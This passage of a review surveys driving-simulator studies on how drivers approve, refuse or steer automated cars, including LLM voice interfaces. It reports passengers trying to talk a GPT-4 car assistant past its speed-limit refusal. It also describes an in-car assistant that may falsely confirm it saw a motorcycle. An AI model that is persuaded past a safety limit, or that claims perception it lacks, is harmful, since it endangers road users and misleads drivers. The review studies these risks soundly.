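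Participants followed more closely with the joystick than when they drove manually, the opposite of what Shah and colleagues found. Siebert and colleagues suggest that the pedals made the manual gaps larger, because braking a little too hard opens up a large gap, whereas the joystick let people stop at the smallest gap that still felt comfortable. The two studies used different controls and instructions, so the difference in results may have little to do with how cautious people want an automated car to be. But it suggests that a precise control can lead people to choose smaller safety margins.

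In the Lüneburg experiment, a recorded message always named the manoeuvre, so participants never chose one. The experiment therefore measured how starting a manoeuvre affects perceived control. Choosing one may have a larger effect, as choosing the heading did in the cockpit experiment. To separate the two effects in a car, one group of drivers would need to decide when to pass a truck, while another started overtakes that the car announced. Both groups would need the same control over the gap. Drivers would also need to be free to ignore the joystick, since Siebert and colleagues point out that people may use it much less without prompts.

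The experiment by Siebert and colleagues would need additions to measure trust and calibration. They did not ask about trust, and the car carried out every manoeuvre without a mistake. It never had to refuse an order, because participants could not ask for anything dangerous. If the car had begun one of the overtakes with a motorcycle in the next lane, the researchers could have seen whether people who had just moved the joystick noticed the motorcycle sooner than those who were only watching.

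## Experiments in which the driver approves, refuses or stops an action

Drivers in the Lüneburg joystick experiment could have refused a manoeuvre by not touching the joystick, but none did. Other researchers have designed experiments in which a simulated car either proposes an action and waits for the driver's approval, much as production cars do when they request confirmation of a lane change, or announces an action that the driver can stop. Some of these researchers also measured trust. In one experiment, drivers approved manoeuvres that ended in collisions.

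### Telling the driver or asking the driver

Du and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared a car that asks permission to act with one that only explains its actions. Each of the 32 participants took four short drives in a simulated Level 4 car. On one drive, the car said nothing about its actions. On another, it gave its reason seven seconds before acting, for example "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." On a third, it gave the reason just after acting. On the fourth, it gave the reason in advance and then asked for permission, which participants granted or refused aloud. If they refused, the car did not carry out the action.

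Each drive contained three unexpected events, such as a police car approaching from behind with its siren on. Afterwards, participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale, with questions about qualities such as the car's competence and predictability. They also rated how well eight adjectives, including "reliable" and "intelligent", described the car, and the average of these ratings measured preference. After all four drives, they ranked the four versions by how much they had trusted the car.

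In Du and colleagues' experiment, participants gave higher ratings to the car that gave an explanation and then acted than to the car that asked for permission. Du and colleagues had expected people to trust the car most when it asked. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if asking had no effect.

| Measure | Explaining and then acting, compared with explaining and then asking | *p* |
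|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | Higher | 0.04 |
| Preference | Higher | 0.031 |
| Rating as "intelligent" | Higher | 0.041 |
| Trust ranking | No reliable difference | 0.308 |

Participants clearly ranked the car that asked above the silent car, but they did not give it reliably higher trust ratings. Judging by the ratings, hearing the reason in advance raised participants' trust, and being asked for permission cancelled some of that gain. The p-values for the three reliable differences are all close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a repeat of the experiment might not find all three.

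Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. A car that asks may seem less capable, because it apparently can't decide by itself. Participants may also have found it a burden to judge each situation in a limited time. The intelligence ratings support the first reason, although "intelligent" was only one of the eight adjectives. The evidence for a burden is weaker, since mental workload did not differ reliably between the four drives.

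The questions themselves may also have made the car seem less capable. When the car explained and then acted, it changed its route because of heavy traffic, but when it asked permission, it proposed a new route because it could not make out the lane markings. Its message, "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", would have revealed a weakness even if it had not been a question. The car also asked whether to pull over for the police car, which a competent driver would do without asking. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the car could drive safely entirely on its own, so these questions must have seemed odd. People might react differently to a car that asks about a matter of taste, such as whether to pass a slow truck or stay behind it.

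Du and colleagues think the tie in the ranking may have arisen because participants had their own idea of trust, which did not match the questionnaire. A simpler explanation is the wording of the ranking form, which described the four versions by when they gave information and asked people to rank them on that basis. Participants ranked the two versions that gave information before the event above the other two. They may have been ranking the timing of the information, with little thought for the question that followed it.

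In this experiment, the car never made a mistake and participants could not take the wheel, so refusing an action could never prevent a crash. Complete trust would have been correct, so participants' lower trust in the car that asked was slightly worse calibrated. In a Level 2 car that does make mistakes, the same drop in trust could be useful. Du and colleagues did not measure perceived control, so participants may have felt more in control of the car that asked even though they trusted it less.

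### Approving what the car cannot see

Asking the driver to approve an action makes more sense when the driver can see something the car can't. Walch, Baumann and colleagues (2017) tested this with 18 people in a simulator in *Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles*. When the car came up behind a slow or stationary vehicle, it could not overtake by itself because its sensors did not reach far enough or something blocked them. At a T junction, it could join the main road without help, but only very slowly. In each case the driver could look at the traffic and approve the manoeuvre on a touch screen. The researchers had asked participants to play a quiz game on a tablet while the car drove, so they had to look up from the game to check the traffic.

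Walch and colleagues compared three ways of approving an overtake. In the simplest, the driver tapped "overtake now" and the car pulled out. In the countdown version, that button stayed inactive for the first 3.5 to 6 seconds, depending on the situation. In the version with a confirmation dialogue, the driver first tapped "plan overtaking". The car then indicated which traffic to check, and pulled out only when the driver tapped a second button labelled "lane free".

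Each participant faced all three situations with each version, for a total of 162 trials, 54 per version. In six trials, the participant approved the manoeuvre at the wrong time.

| Version | Head-on collision | Overtook on an unclear stretch, finished just in time | Approved a merge despite traffic, cancelled in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tap | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Countdown | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
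| Confirmation dialogue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the six mistakes happened with the dialogue, which is encouraging but far from conclusive. If all three versions had been equally risky, there would still have been about an 8% chance of this result. That estimate treats the trials as independent, although each person contributed nine.

The dialogue might plausibly work because a driver who taps "lane free" is stating a fact about the road, which is harder to do without looking than expressing a wish by tapping "overtake now". BMW's confirmation by a glance at the door mirror follows similar reasoning. The reminder to check can't by itself explain the difference, since drivers in the countdown version also heard what to check once the button became active.

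All six mistakes came after the participant had succeeded at least once with the same version. This would be expected if approving becomes a habit, like filling in Bainbridge's plant log, but with so few mistakes it could easily be chance.

Despite the extra step, workload and usability ratings were almost the same for all three versions. Fifteen of the 18 participants found the single tap the most self-explanatory, but participants most often picked the dialogue as suitable for overtaking. In nearly four fifths of the trials, participants said afterwards that they would not have preferred to do the manoeuvre by hand.

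Walch and colleagues gave the simulated car no safety features that would stop it, so it obeyed every approval. A car under UN Regulation No. 171 must check the lane again after the driver approves, but in the simulator the driver was the only check. The car told anyone who wanted to overtake, "you are responsible for the maneuver." That gave sole responsibility to a person who had been answering quiz questions a few seconds earlier. Some participants may still have assumed that the car would refuse an obviously dangerous order, but Walch and colleagues did not measure trust, so this is unknown. Participants used the cancel button to stop both of the badly timed merges.

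### When the car can refuse

*Strong Together* (2020) describes an experiment in which the driver could request an action but the car made the final decision. In one situation, a pedestrian stood at a crossing without intending to cross, and without a request from the driver, the car waited for 30 seconds. In the other, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and waited for a large gap.

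The 24 participants tried two ways of getting the car to go sooner. One was a pair of buttons, "Go" and "Stop". The other was a dialogue in which the car described the situation and the driver answered, for example by choosing a gap on the screen. In both designs, the car would not use a gap that was too small. Participants also rode in a car they could not influence and in one they could take over and drive manually.

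| Version | Average feeling of autonomy | Average time to finish both situations |
|---|---|---|
| No way to intervene | 1.65 | 185 s |
| Go and Stop buttons | 3.76 | 139 s |
| Dialogue | 3.85 | 152 s |
| Manual takeover | 4.28 | 140 s |

Autonomy here is the feeling of acting by one's own choice, which is close to perceived control. The two buttons produced about 80% of the difference in autonomy between having no influence and being able to take the wheel. In the joystick experiment, starting the manoeuvres produced only half of the corresponding difference in perceived control. The scales were different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a likely reason for the buttons' larger effect is that "Go" ended a pointless wait, while the joystick started manoeuvres that the car would otherwise have carried out in the same way. In the interviews, participants complained 13 times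 that the car they could not influence was slow. Some of what they missed may have been a car that did what they wanted, rather than the act of commanding it.

Participants reported greater demands on their attention when they could influence the car. On a workload questionnaire, they rated these demands at 12 when they could not intervene, 44 with the buttons, 42 with the dialogue and 57 when they could take over. The added demand might be an advantage in a Level 2 car, which the driver must supervise, but it is a drawback in a car that needs no supervision. A few participants disliked having to stay attentive.

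Several participants also wanted more control than the buttons gave them. One comment in the interview notes reads "Deceives control (but no real control)". The complaint is fair in that pressing "Go" does not make the car go. But the same restriction prevents the head-on collisions that participants caused in the experiment by Walch and colleagues, as long as the car can judge the gap, which it always could in this simulator. When a truck blocks its sensors, a car has to rely on the driver's judgement of the gap and can't check it, so the protection is missing when the car most needs the driver's help.

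The pedestrian in *Strong Together* never stepped into the road, so "Go" was always the right answer at the crossing, and careless participants did as well as observant ones. Participants mentioned trust in the interviews, but no questionnaire measured it. The results therefore concern the feeling of autonomy and do not show whether participants trusted the car more or whether their trust was better calibrated.

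### Approval by doing nothing

In some designs, the driver approves an action by not objecting, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Hock, Babel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Opt-Out Permission Policies to Maximize the Use of Automated Driving*, applied this to switching on the automation. They hoped to persuade sceptical drivers to use it, because people tend to keep the default in other decisions, such as organ donation.

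Nineteen students drove a simulated Level 3 car through a city, along a country road and on a motorway. The automation became available from time to time, for instance before a traffic jam. For six students, it switched itself on after a ten-second countdown unless they pressed a button to prevent it. Seven others saw a similar countdown but stayed in manual mode unless they pressed a button to activate the automation. The remaining six had a single activation button and no countdown.

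The default had no detectable benefit. The automation drove 89% of the way in the group where it switched itself on, 84% in the group that had to opt in, and 94% in the group with the single button. Nearly everyone used the automation nearly all the time, so there was little room for a default to increase its use. Trust did not differ between the groups either, but with six or seven people in each, only a very large difference would have shown up. Participants found the self-activating version more persuasive and tended to find it more patronising.

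The students usually pressed the button themselves before the countdown ended, and it ran out in only 13% of cases. Hock and colleagues still describe several awkward moments in this group of six. One driver was approaching the end of a traffic jam at about 100 km/h when a voice announced that the automation would switch on in ten seconds. The driver thought it was already on and had to brake hard to avoid a collision. Engineers call this *mode confusion*, a mistaken belief about whether the person or the automation is driving. On the motorway, the automation switched itself on while a driver was changing lanes and steered back into the original lane. In the city, a driver concentrating on a difficult junction missed the announcement and was surprised when the car took over.

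Under the design's rules, the driver at the junction had given permission by staying silent. Silence can mean that the driver agrees, has not decided yet or has not heard the question, and the car responds the same way in each case. An explicit yes at least shows that the driver knew there was a question. It also marks the moment when control changes hands, which is why Hock and colleagues blame the confusion on the lack of a deliberate action. The results don't show how often such confusion would occur, but one near-collision among six people is a reason for caution.

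Tesla's unconfirmed lane changes also go ahead unless the driver intervenes. Mode confusion is less likely here because the car is already steering, but the driver can still miss the announcement, and the lane change then goes ahead as if the driver had agreed to it.

### Buttons in a car that needs no help

Engineers expect a Level 5 car to drive without help from its passengers, but passengers may still want some influence. In a Delft master's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle*, Avgousti (2025) tested two optional buttons with 36 people in virtual reality. With "Inform", passengers asked the car to be more careful, and it usually slowed down. With "Intervene", they overrode the car, making it stop if it was moving and drive on if it was stopping. After seven seconds the car returned to its normal behaviour.

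Every participant rode first without buttons, then with buttons, and finally with buttons and explanations. They filled in the trust questionnaire only after the last ride. Avgousti then grouped them by what they had written about the buttons. The 17 who liked the buttons gave the car an average trust score of 5.03 out of 7, and the other 19 gave it 4.35 (*p* = 0.047).

The thesis treats this as evidence that control buttons increase trust, but the comparison can't show that, because people who are at ease with automation may trust the car more and also be more positive about its features. The scores would then differ even if the buttons had no effect. Consistent with this, participants who had said before the experiment that they were comfortable with automation tended to trust the car more afterwards (a correlation of 0.48). To isolate the effect of the buttons, Avgousti would have needed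 to also measure trust after the ride without them, or to give them to a random half of the participants.

Twenty-four of the 36 participants preferred the ride with buttons alone to the ride without buttons, and 12 preferred to have no buttons. One of the 12 explained that having control without explanations was stressful "because I feel like I HAVE to intervene." Another participant felt reassured by having the option, though they hardly used it. The comparison is imperfect because Avgousti had told participants to press the buttons as much as they could on the second ride, to learn how they worked. Too much pressing could cause a minor collision, which may have put some of them off. The ride that 32 participants ranked as the most comfortable always came last, when they were most used to the car.

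On the final ride, participants pressed the buttons about seven times on average. Avgousti regarded a press as unnecessary if it did not prevent a collision, and by that standard the participants relied on the car too little. But the simulated car had no indicators and ignored traffic lights and speed limits, so participants who slowed it down may have had good reasons. Avgousti acknowledges that people may also intervene for comfort, for instance to avoid last-second braking.

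A passenger's trust may also depend on whether a person or the car is driving. *When Three Share the Ride* reports a virtual reality experiment in which 36 people travelled in groups of three. On some trips, one member of each group drove the other two, and on others the car drove itself. The passengers trusted the human driver more than the automated car (4.60 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale), although they had no control in either case.

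The automated car did not signal its turns and sometimes stopped for no apparent reason, and the passengers noticed. Some groups consisted of friends, who may have been reluctant to give each other low ratings. For these reasons, it would be hasty to conclude that people want a human in charge regardless of what the machine can do. The result does show that trust can rise without any increase in a person's own control, so a manufacturer can't assume that giving each passenger a button is the way to reassure them.

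The passengers had a trigger to hold down whenever they lost trust. It recorded their reactions for the researchers but gave them no control over the car. In the automated trips, passengers who held it longer tended to give lower trust ratings afterwards, with a correlation of −0.41. *When Three Share the Ride* proposes that future cars could respond to such a signal by slowing down or explaining their actions.

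### Langer's illusion of control

People can feel more in control of an automated car even without a button to press. *Automation's Not Perfect But Neither Are We* (2023) reports an online study of 99 people and a short experiment with 21. Participants felt more in control when the car gave them more information about its behaviour and when it presented the information in a more human way. In a follow-up by the same research group, *Cognitive Biases in User Interaction with Automated Vehicles* (2025), 34 people watched videos of real automated rides. They again showed signs of illusory control, though these depended heavily on the traffic situation.

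The term "illusion of control" comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who defined it in *The Illusion of Control* (1975) as expecting a higher chance of success than the facts justify. Langer predicted that people would become overconfident in games of chance that resembled games of skill, for example by letting them choose, compete or get involved. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe one of the experiments, in which some people received their lottery numbers over successive days and others received them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange their tickets for ones in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who received their numbers over successive days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

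An overtake button has several of the features that Langer listed, but it may not create the same illusion, because later studies have weakened the evidence that choice has this effect. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried four times to reproduce the lottery effect and failed each time. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one of them, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random. Those who chose rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others at 5.45.

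Klusowski and colleagues also explain why Langer's participants might have held on to tickets they had chosen. They may have liked the picture on the ticket, or feared the regret of giving away a winner. Some people also believe from the start that one ticket is luckier than the rest. If they can choose, they take that ticket and feel confident because of a belief they already held.

The feeling of control measured in the studies of automated cars also differs from the illusion Langer defined. A person who hears that the car is about to brake may say, without being mistaken, that they feel more in control because the braking won't surprise them. The feeling is an illusion in Langer's sense only if the person also expects the ride to go better than it will, or believes they can change what the car does. A questionnaire about the feeling of control can't distinguish these cases.

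A driver who approves or rejects overtakes can improve the odds of a safe one, unlike someone choosing a lottery ticket. If a car proposes 100 overtakes, ten of them unsafe, and the driver approves all the safe ones and rejects six of the unsafe ones, then 90 of the 94 overtakes carried out are safe. That is about 96%, compared with 90% of those proposed, so the driver is right to trust an approved overtake more than an unapproved one. The driver is overconfident only if they expect a higher share to be safe, say 99%. None of these experiments on cars could detect such overconfidence, because none asked drivers how many overtakes they expected to go well and compared the answers with what happened.

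### When a comforting button misleads

A button can give drivers limited control without misleading them, provided it doesn't lead them to believe they have more. In *Strong Together*, "Go" is a request, and a driver who knows that the car may refuse understands it correctly. In the Lüneburg experiment, participants wrongly believed that the direction of the joystick determined the manoeuvre. This deception was harmless in a simulator, but a manufacturer that sold such a joystick would be misleading drivers about their control over the car.

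The harm done by a false belief about a control depends on the driver's job. If a passenger in a Level 4 taxi presses a "slow down" button that isn't connected to anything, the ride is no more dangerous than before. But the passenger may feel cheated on finding out, and may then doubt the buttons that do work, including one for stopping in an emergency. A false belief is more dangerous for a Level 2 driver, who may use the control instead of braking or steering. In the Dutch version of Tesla's FSD, for example, switching off the indicator may not cancel a lane change already in progress. A driver who expects it to, and reaches for the indicator first on seeing a motorcycle beside the car, could lose the time needed to brake or steer.

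## Experiments in which the driver points out a hazard, states a goal or speaks

A driver who approves an overtake has to judge the whole manoeuvre, including the gap. Researchers have also tested cars that need less from the driver, who might point out that a truck is about to pull out, ask the car to stop for a friend on the pavement, or just mention being late. The car then works out what to do and usually makes the final decision on whether to do it.

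### Pointing out a hazard

Engineers at Honda Research Institute Europe developed *prediction-level cooperation*, in which the driver helps the car predict what other vehicles will do. The driver's hint changes the prediction on which the car bases its plan, rather than changing the plan directly as an overtake button does. People can often foresee things that the software can't. A driver who has watched a truck come down a slip road knows that it must move over before its lane ends, but software that uses only position and speed may predict that it will go straight on.

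Wang, Weisswange and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level*, added hints from the driver to an automated driving system that had already driven on public motorways.

1. The car estimates how likely each nearby vehicle is to change lanes. The truck doesn't match any of its patterns for cutting in, so the car expects it to stay in its lane.
2. The driver looks at the truck and presses a button.
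3. An eye tracker measures the direction of the driver's gaze, and the software selects the vehicle that deviates from it by the smallest angle. Using an angle keeps small tracking errors from ruling out distant vehicles.
4. The software assumes that a selected vehicle on the right will move left, and the reverse, and sets the probability of that lane change to 1.
5. The car recalculates its path, weighing safety, speed and comfort as usual. It may slow down gently to leave a gap, or change lanes if there is room.
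6. The probability stays at 1 until the truck has changed lanes or no longer matters, for example because the car has passed it.

Wang and colleagues argue that a hint can't compromise safety, because the driver only adds a prediction and the car still chooses the manoeuvre. This is mostly convincing, since a hint can't order the car into an occupied lane and the car is no less capable without one. But the car gives the prediction a probability of 1, and no driver can be that certain. If the truck stays where it is, the car will have slowed down or changed lanes unnecessarily, which carries a small risk in dense traffic.

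*Watch out!* (Wang, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth, 2020), the first experiment on hints, used a hidden experimenter in place of real automation. Participants in a driving simulator looked at a vehicle that seemed dangerous and said "watch out", and the experimenter then made the car slow down or change lanes, following a fixed protocol. Participants found the idea useful but wanted to see what the car was predicting and planning. Their trust did not rise reliably, even though the comparison favoured the hints, since the car without them could not predict anything. Speech was also too slow when the car was closing in quickly on another vehicle.

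In *Hybrid Eyes*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with the working system. Drivers now confirmed their gaze with a double tap on the steering wheel, and a screen showed the car's plan and the lane changes it expected. Fifteen people, 13 of them men, took three simulated motorway drives of about 12 minutes each. They could give hints only on the second drive, so any improvement from practice alone should have persisted on the third. The scenarios included merging traffic and a swerving drunk driver.

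Participants gave an average of 9.75 hints, and about half of them changed what the car did. The car drove better with hints by the study's measures. It came within two seconds of the vehicle ahead 4.8 times on average, compared with 7.0 times without hints, and spent about a fifth less time that close. Trust did not differ reliably between drives with and without hints on any of the questionnaire's six scales.

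With only 15 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in trust. Some drives also had faulty steering, which may have affected participants' ratings even though the researchers told them to disregard it. The interviews suggest another reason why trust didn't rise. Pointing out hazards made some participants think that the car couldn't detect them itself. Four participants felt obliged to give hints, which made the car seem less trustworthy.

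The study had no separate questionnaire on perceived control, but the interviews give some evidence about it. Six participants saw value in the hints and enjoyed contributing. In the 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues had suggested that hints might make a ride more comfortable even when they barely changed the car's path, because people would feel more in control. The interviews are evidence against this, since nine of the 15 participants found it annoying and confusing when the car did not visibly react. People may not feel much in control if their input has no visible effect half the time. In the Lüneburg joystick experiment, by contrast, a manoeuvre followed every joystick movement.

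A hint could have no effect because the car already had enough room, because the vehicle was more than 100 metres away and so left out of the car's plans, or because those plans assumed that nobody would cross a solid line. Drivers could not easily tell these cases apart, and 11 of the 15 said that the car's behaviour after a hint was sometimes unclear. This could miscalibrate trust, because a driver whose hint has no effect could conclude that the car has the truck under control when it has disregarded the warning. If the screen had shown the reason clearly, the same hint could have taught the driver something about the car's limits.

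### Telling the car that a pedestrian is harmless

Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, gave drivers the opposite task. When the car cannot confidently predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road, it brakes unless the driver indicates that the pedestrian will not. The researchers chose this division because people are poor at watching continuously for hazards a machine has missed, but good at judging whether a particular person is about to cross.

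Eighteen people played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove through a city at 40 to 50 km/h. An alarm sounded six seconds before the car was due to brake for a pedestrian. Some pedestrians were about to cross, while others were standing still, for instance looking at a phone. Participants tried four ways of keeping the car moving when braking was unnecessary. In two, they pressed the accelerator, with or without a display of what the car had recognised. In the other two, they changed the car's prediction with a button on the steering wheel or by touching the pedestrian on a screen.

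| Method | Correct outcomes | Failed to stop for a crossing pedestrian | Average preference (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, no display | 89% | 4 of 54 | 3.50 |
| Accelerator and display | 87% | 6 of 54 | 3.06 |
| Button and display | 79% | 8 of 53 | 1.61 |
| Touch screen | 91% | 4 of 53 | 1.83 |

Participants performed worst with the button, although they liked it best. Kuribayashi and colleagues think the button divided participants' attention, because they had to look at the screen and operate a control elsewhere, whereas touching the pedestrian combined the two. The difference between four and eight missed pedestrians could easily be chance. Even so, the ranking shows that drivers' preferences don't reliably indicate how well they supervise. Both ways of correcting the prediction also took less effort than the accelerator, so a design can feel easier without making people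 more accurate.

A driver's mistake is much more dangerous here than in Honda's system, because wrongly telling the car that a pedestrian will stay put removes its caution, whereas wrongly warning Honda's car about a truck makes it too cautious. Drivers who have just looked up from a game are the most likely to make this mistake. Kuribayashi and colleagues intend such a car to brake by itself if the pedestrian is in the way, but they did not build this into the simulator, which always followed the driver's answer.

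They did not measure trust with a questionnaire either. Some participants wrote in comments that the car's requests did not match their own sense of risk, and that this lowered their trust. This fits what some participants said in *Hybrid Eyes*.

### Changing the goal during the drive

A driver may also want to go somewhere new for reasons unrelated to the car's abilities. Zhang, You and colleagues (2024), in *Find My Friend*, studied a car that helps the driver look for someone on the pavement. The driver gives it a photograph, and both search as the car drives at 40 km/h. Two simulator experiments compared ways to proceed, depending on whether the driver or the car saw the friend first.

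In the first experiment, 28 drivers spotted the friend before the car did. They either took the wheel and parked near the friend, or pressed a button that told the car to park there. In the second, with 31 drivers, the car found the friend first. It then either asked for approval to stop or stopped without asking.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the car showed on the windscreen. The simplest version displayed what the car was doing, such as scanning faces. The second added reasons, such as by marking which pedestrians the car had ruled out. The third added predictions and uncertainty, including when the car would arrive and how closely each face matched the photograph. Every participant tried all three versions with both ways of reaching the friend and filled in Jian's trust questionnaire after each.

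| | Giving the car more to do | Showing the driver more |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: command instead of manual parking | Less visual demand and time pressure; no reliable change in trust | Higher trust |
| Second experiment: stopping without approval | Less visual demand and stress; no reliable change in trust | Higher trust |

Handing over more of the task therefore made it easier but had little effect on trust, while showing more information raised trust regardless of how the car reached the friend. These results suggest that a better display would raise trust ratings more than an extra button would. Zhang and colleagues measured how far drivers felt that they and the car depended on each other, but did not measure perceived control itself. In interviews after the second experiment, some participants said that being asked made them feel more in control, and others found it a bother.

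Du and colleagues had found lower trust ratings when a car asked permission, but some of its questions revealed weaknesses in its driving. Asking whether to stop for a friend doesn't reveal a weakness, because even a perfect driver can't know whether the passenger has time to chat. Other differences between the experiments could also explain why their results differ, and the lack of a reliable difference in trust doesn't prove that asking has no effect.

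The higher trust may not have been better calibrated. Each trip lasted about 72 seconds, and in the planned scenarios the car stopped for the right person, so participants never had to decide whether to believe a doubtful match. The third display could well help with that decision, since a driver who sees a 60% match has a reason to look again. One participant valued the percentages for this purpose. To test whether the display helps, researchers would need to have the car sometimes pick out a stranger and check whether drivers rejected weak matches more often than strong ones.

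In Zhang and colleagues' general scheme, the car goes ahead if the driver does not answer the question, although participants in the experiment had to press a button. Stopping for the wrong person is usually just embarrassing, but it can be dangerous because the car has to cross to the kerb, perhaps in front of a cyclist.

### From "I'm late" to a driving speed

A spoken order to change lanes works much like pressing a button, but a remark such as "I'm late" is harder to handle because it names neither a manoeuvre nor a speed. Software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can interpret such remarks. Engineers at Purdue University tested this in a real automated car with a system called Talk2Drive and presented the work in September 2024.

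Speech-recognition software turns the passenger's words into text. The language model uses this text and a prompt written for the driving situation to produce a command that a computer can run. In an invented example, the car is doing 40 km/h where the limit is 50 and keeping a two-second gap to the car ahead. If the passenger says "I'm late", the model might set a target speed of 48 km/h and a gap of 1.5 seconds. The ordinary control software then steers, brakes and accelerates to meet those targets.

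Engineers can put limits in at least three places. They can instruct the language model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model may misinterpret the instruction or a passenger may persuade it to comply. They can restrict the model to a fixed set of commands. *Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction* (2026) takes this approach, adding a language model with a restricted command language to a conventional driving system and testing it in simulation. Finally, the driving software can check each command against the speed limit and the traffic, a check that doesn't depend on how persuasive the passenger is.

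According to *LLM4AD* (2024), which describes Talk2Drive's field tests, the system runs the slow language model separately from the fast software that controls the vehicle, so the car can keep steering and braking while the model generates a response. This separation doesn't ensure that commands are sensible, however. If the driving software accepts a target of 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the car will drive at 70. The model's delay also makes this kind of system better suited to requests like "I'm late" than to urgent warnings like "watch out".

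The field tests used GPT-4 and measured how often people took over from the car. Depending on the driving scenario, takeovers fell by at least 56.3% and in some cases stopped altogether. Storing a person's earlier requests lowered the takeover rate further, to 0.07, compared with between 0.14 and 0.29 without this memory.

These early results are encouraging for comfort, since people presumably took over less because the car drove more as they liked. They don't show that people trusted the car more, and fewer takeovers are desirable only if people still take over when they need to. A driver who asks for a faster ride and gets it may be content with too small a gap to the car ahead. Researchers could separate comfort from safety by recording which takeovers were made out of preference and which prevented a dangerous situation.

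*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) later ran Talk2Drive's published code with several language models, focusing on delays and whether the models' choices were acceptable. The test found safety-relevant failures even under ideal conditions. It was not meant to estimate how often these failures would occur in everyday driving, so it does not contradict the field tests. But it shows that a good average in a limited trial is not enough for a system that turns free-form speech into vehicle commands.

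### Arguing with a car that refuses

If an automated vehicle can hold a conversation, a passenger can respond when it refuses a request. In *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction*, Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024) first surveyed 50 people about disagreements between human drivers and their passengers. Respondents gave 157 examples. Most arose from different views of what was risky, such as how fast to go or how much distance to keep, and passengers often tried to negotiate.

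In a virtual reality experiment, Stampf and colleagues put 14 people under time pressure to collect a birthday cake for their mother. The automated car refused to exceed the speed limit. In one condition it refused silently, and in five others it used different strategies to deal with the conflict, such as distracting the passenger or appealing to social norms. One group of participants heard fixed warnings, while the other had a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo.

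People preferred the conversation, but they often tried to outsmart the AI to get around the restriction. Each group had only about seven people, so the size of the preference is uncertain. Even in a small sample, these attempts show that passengers may treat a conversational refusal as negotiable. An engineer who relies on the language model to enforce the speed limit therefore needs it to resist every attempt at persuasion.

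A companion study, *Examining Psychological Conflict-Handling Strategies for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Stampf, Colley and colleagues, 2024), tested persuasion strategies in legal conflicts between people and automated cars. None of the strategies made people substantially more compliant, but neutral and positive ones did not lower trust or acceptance compared with using no persuasion. A polite explanation may therefore be worth giving for the passenger's sake, if something else enforces the limit.

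### When good conversation is mistaken for good driving

Conversation may also affect how much people trust the car itself. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), 40 people drove a simulator manually, once alone, once with an assistant that only played scripted remarks, and once with an assistant based on ChatGPT that could hold a conversation. Both assistants used the same voice and made the same sympathetic comments after incidents such as a car cutting in.

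The researchers measured two kinds of trust. *Affective trust* is an emotional bond, such as feeling that the other party cares. *Cognitive trust* is a judgement that the other party is competent and reliable.

| Rating | Scripted assistant | ChatGPT assistant | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 2.63 | 3.77 | Yes |
| Cognitive trust | 4.64 | 4.82 | No |
| Competence | 4.29 | 5.03 | Yes |

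Conversation clearly made participants feel closer to the assistant. The evidence that it also made the assistant seem more capable is mixed, since cognitive trust barely changed but the competence rating on a separate questionnaire did. Participants drove more steadily with the ChatGPT assistant, so talking to it did not obviously distract them.

The participants drove the car themselves, so none of this was trust in automated driving. The assistant was an app on a tablet behind the seat and had no view of the simulated road, but one participant asked it whether it was possible to overtake the vehicle ahead, and another asked why the driver behind was honking. A fluent assistant can give a plausible answer to either question without any information about the traffic.

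Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, warns that assistants in automated cars can mislead drivers about what the car has detected. Most in-car assistants are separate from the driving system, though designers often present them as the car's own voice or face. Some can only observe what the car does and guess at the reason, as a passenger would. A driver who asks "Did you see that motorcycle?" might hear a confident "yes" from software that has no access to what the car's sensors detected. The driver could then stop watching the motorcycle even though the car may not have detected it.

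Connecting the assistant to the driving system would make its explanations more accurate, but if information flows both ways, a passenger's complaint about slow driving could lead the car to drive more aggressively. Hardin also cites an experiment in which using separate voices for the driving system and entertainment made no significant difference to trust. Giving the assistant its own name or voice may therefore not be enough to show people what information it lacks.

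*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) discusses cars in which such software pursues goals, remembers earlier trips and adapts to the driver's answers. When one voice recommends restaurants, explains hazards and announces overtakes, a driver may stop judging each ability separately, and trust would lose what Lee and See call functional specificity. After many good answers about restaurants, the driver may trust the car to detect a motorcycle at dusk, although those answers are no evidence that it can. Feng presents this transfer of trust as a possibility to investigate, and the experiment by Bond and colleagues can't confirm it.

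The same mechanism could interfere with drivers' learning from the car's mistakes. Suppose the car pulls out in front of a van and the assistant apologises, explains the error convincingly and remembers the driver's concern on the next trip. The driver's trust may recover even though the driving software hasn't changed. Feng therefore recommends judging such apologies by both how drivers feel straight afterwards and what they later let the car do.

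To test whether trust in the conversation transfers to the driving, researchers would have to vary the quality of each separately. Four groups could supervise a car that drives well or badly and has an assistant that converses well or badly. If drivers with the assistant that converses well watched the road less, or intervened later when the car made the same mistake, the conversation would have made them rely on driving ability that the car didn't have. Hardin proposes a complementary test in which researchers tell some participants during the drive how loosely the assistant is connected to the driving system, and compare their trust before and after this disclosure.

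## Experiments in which the automation fails

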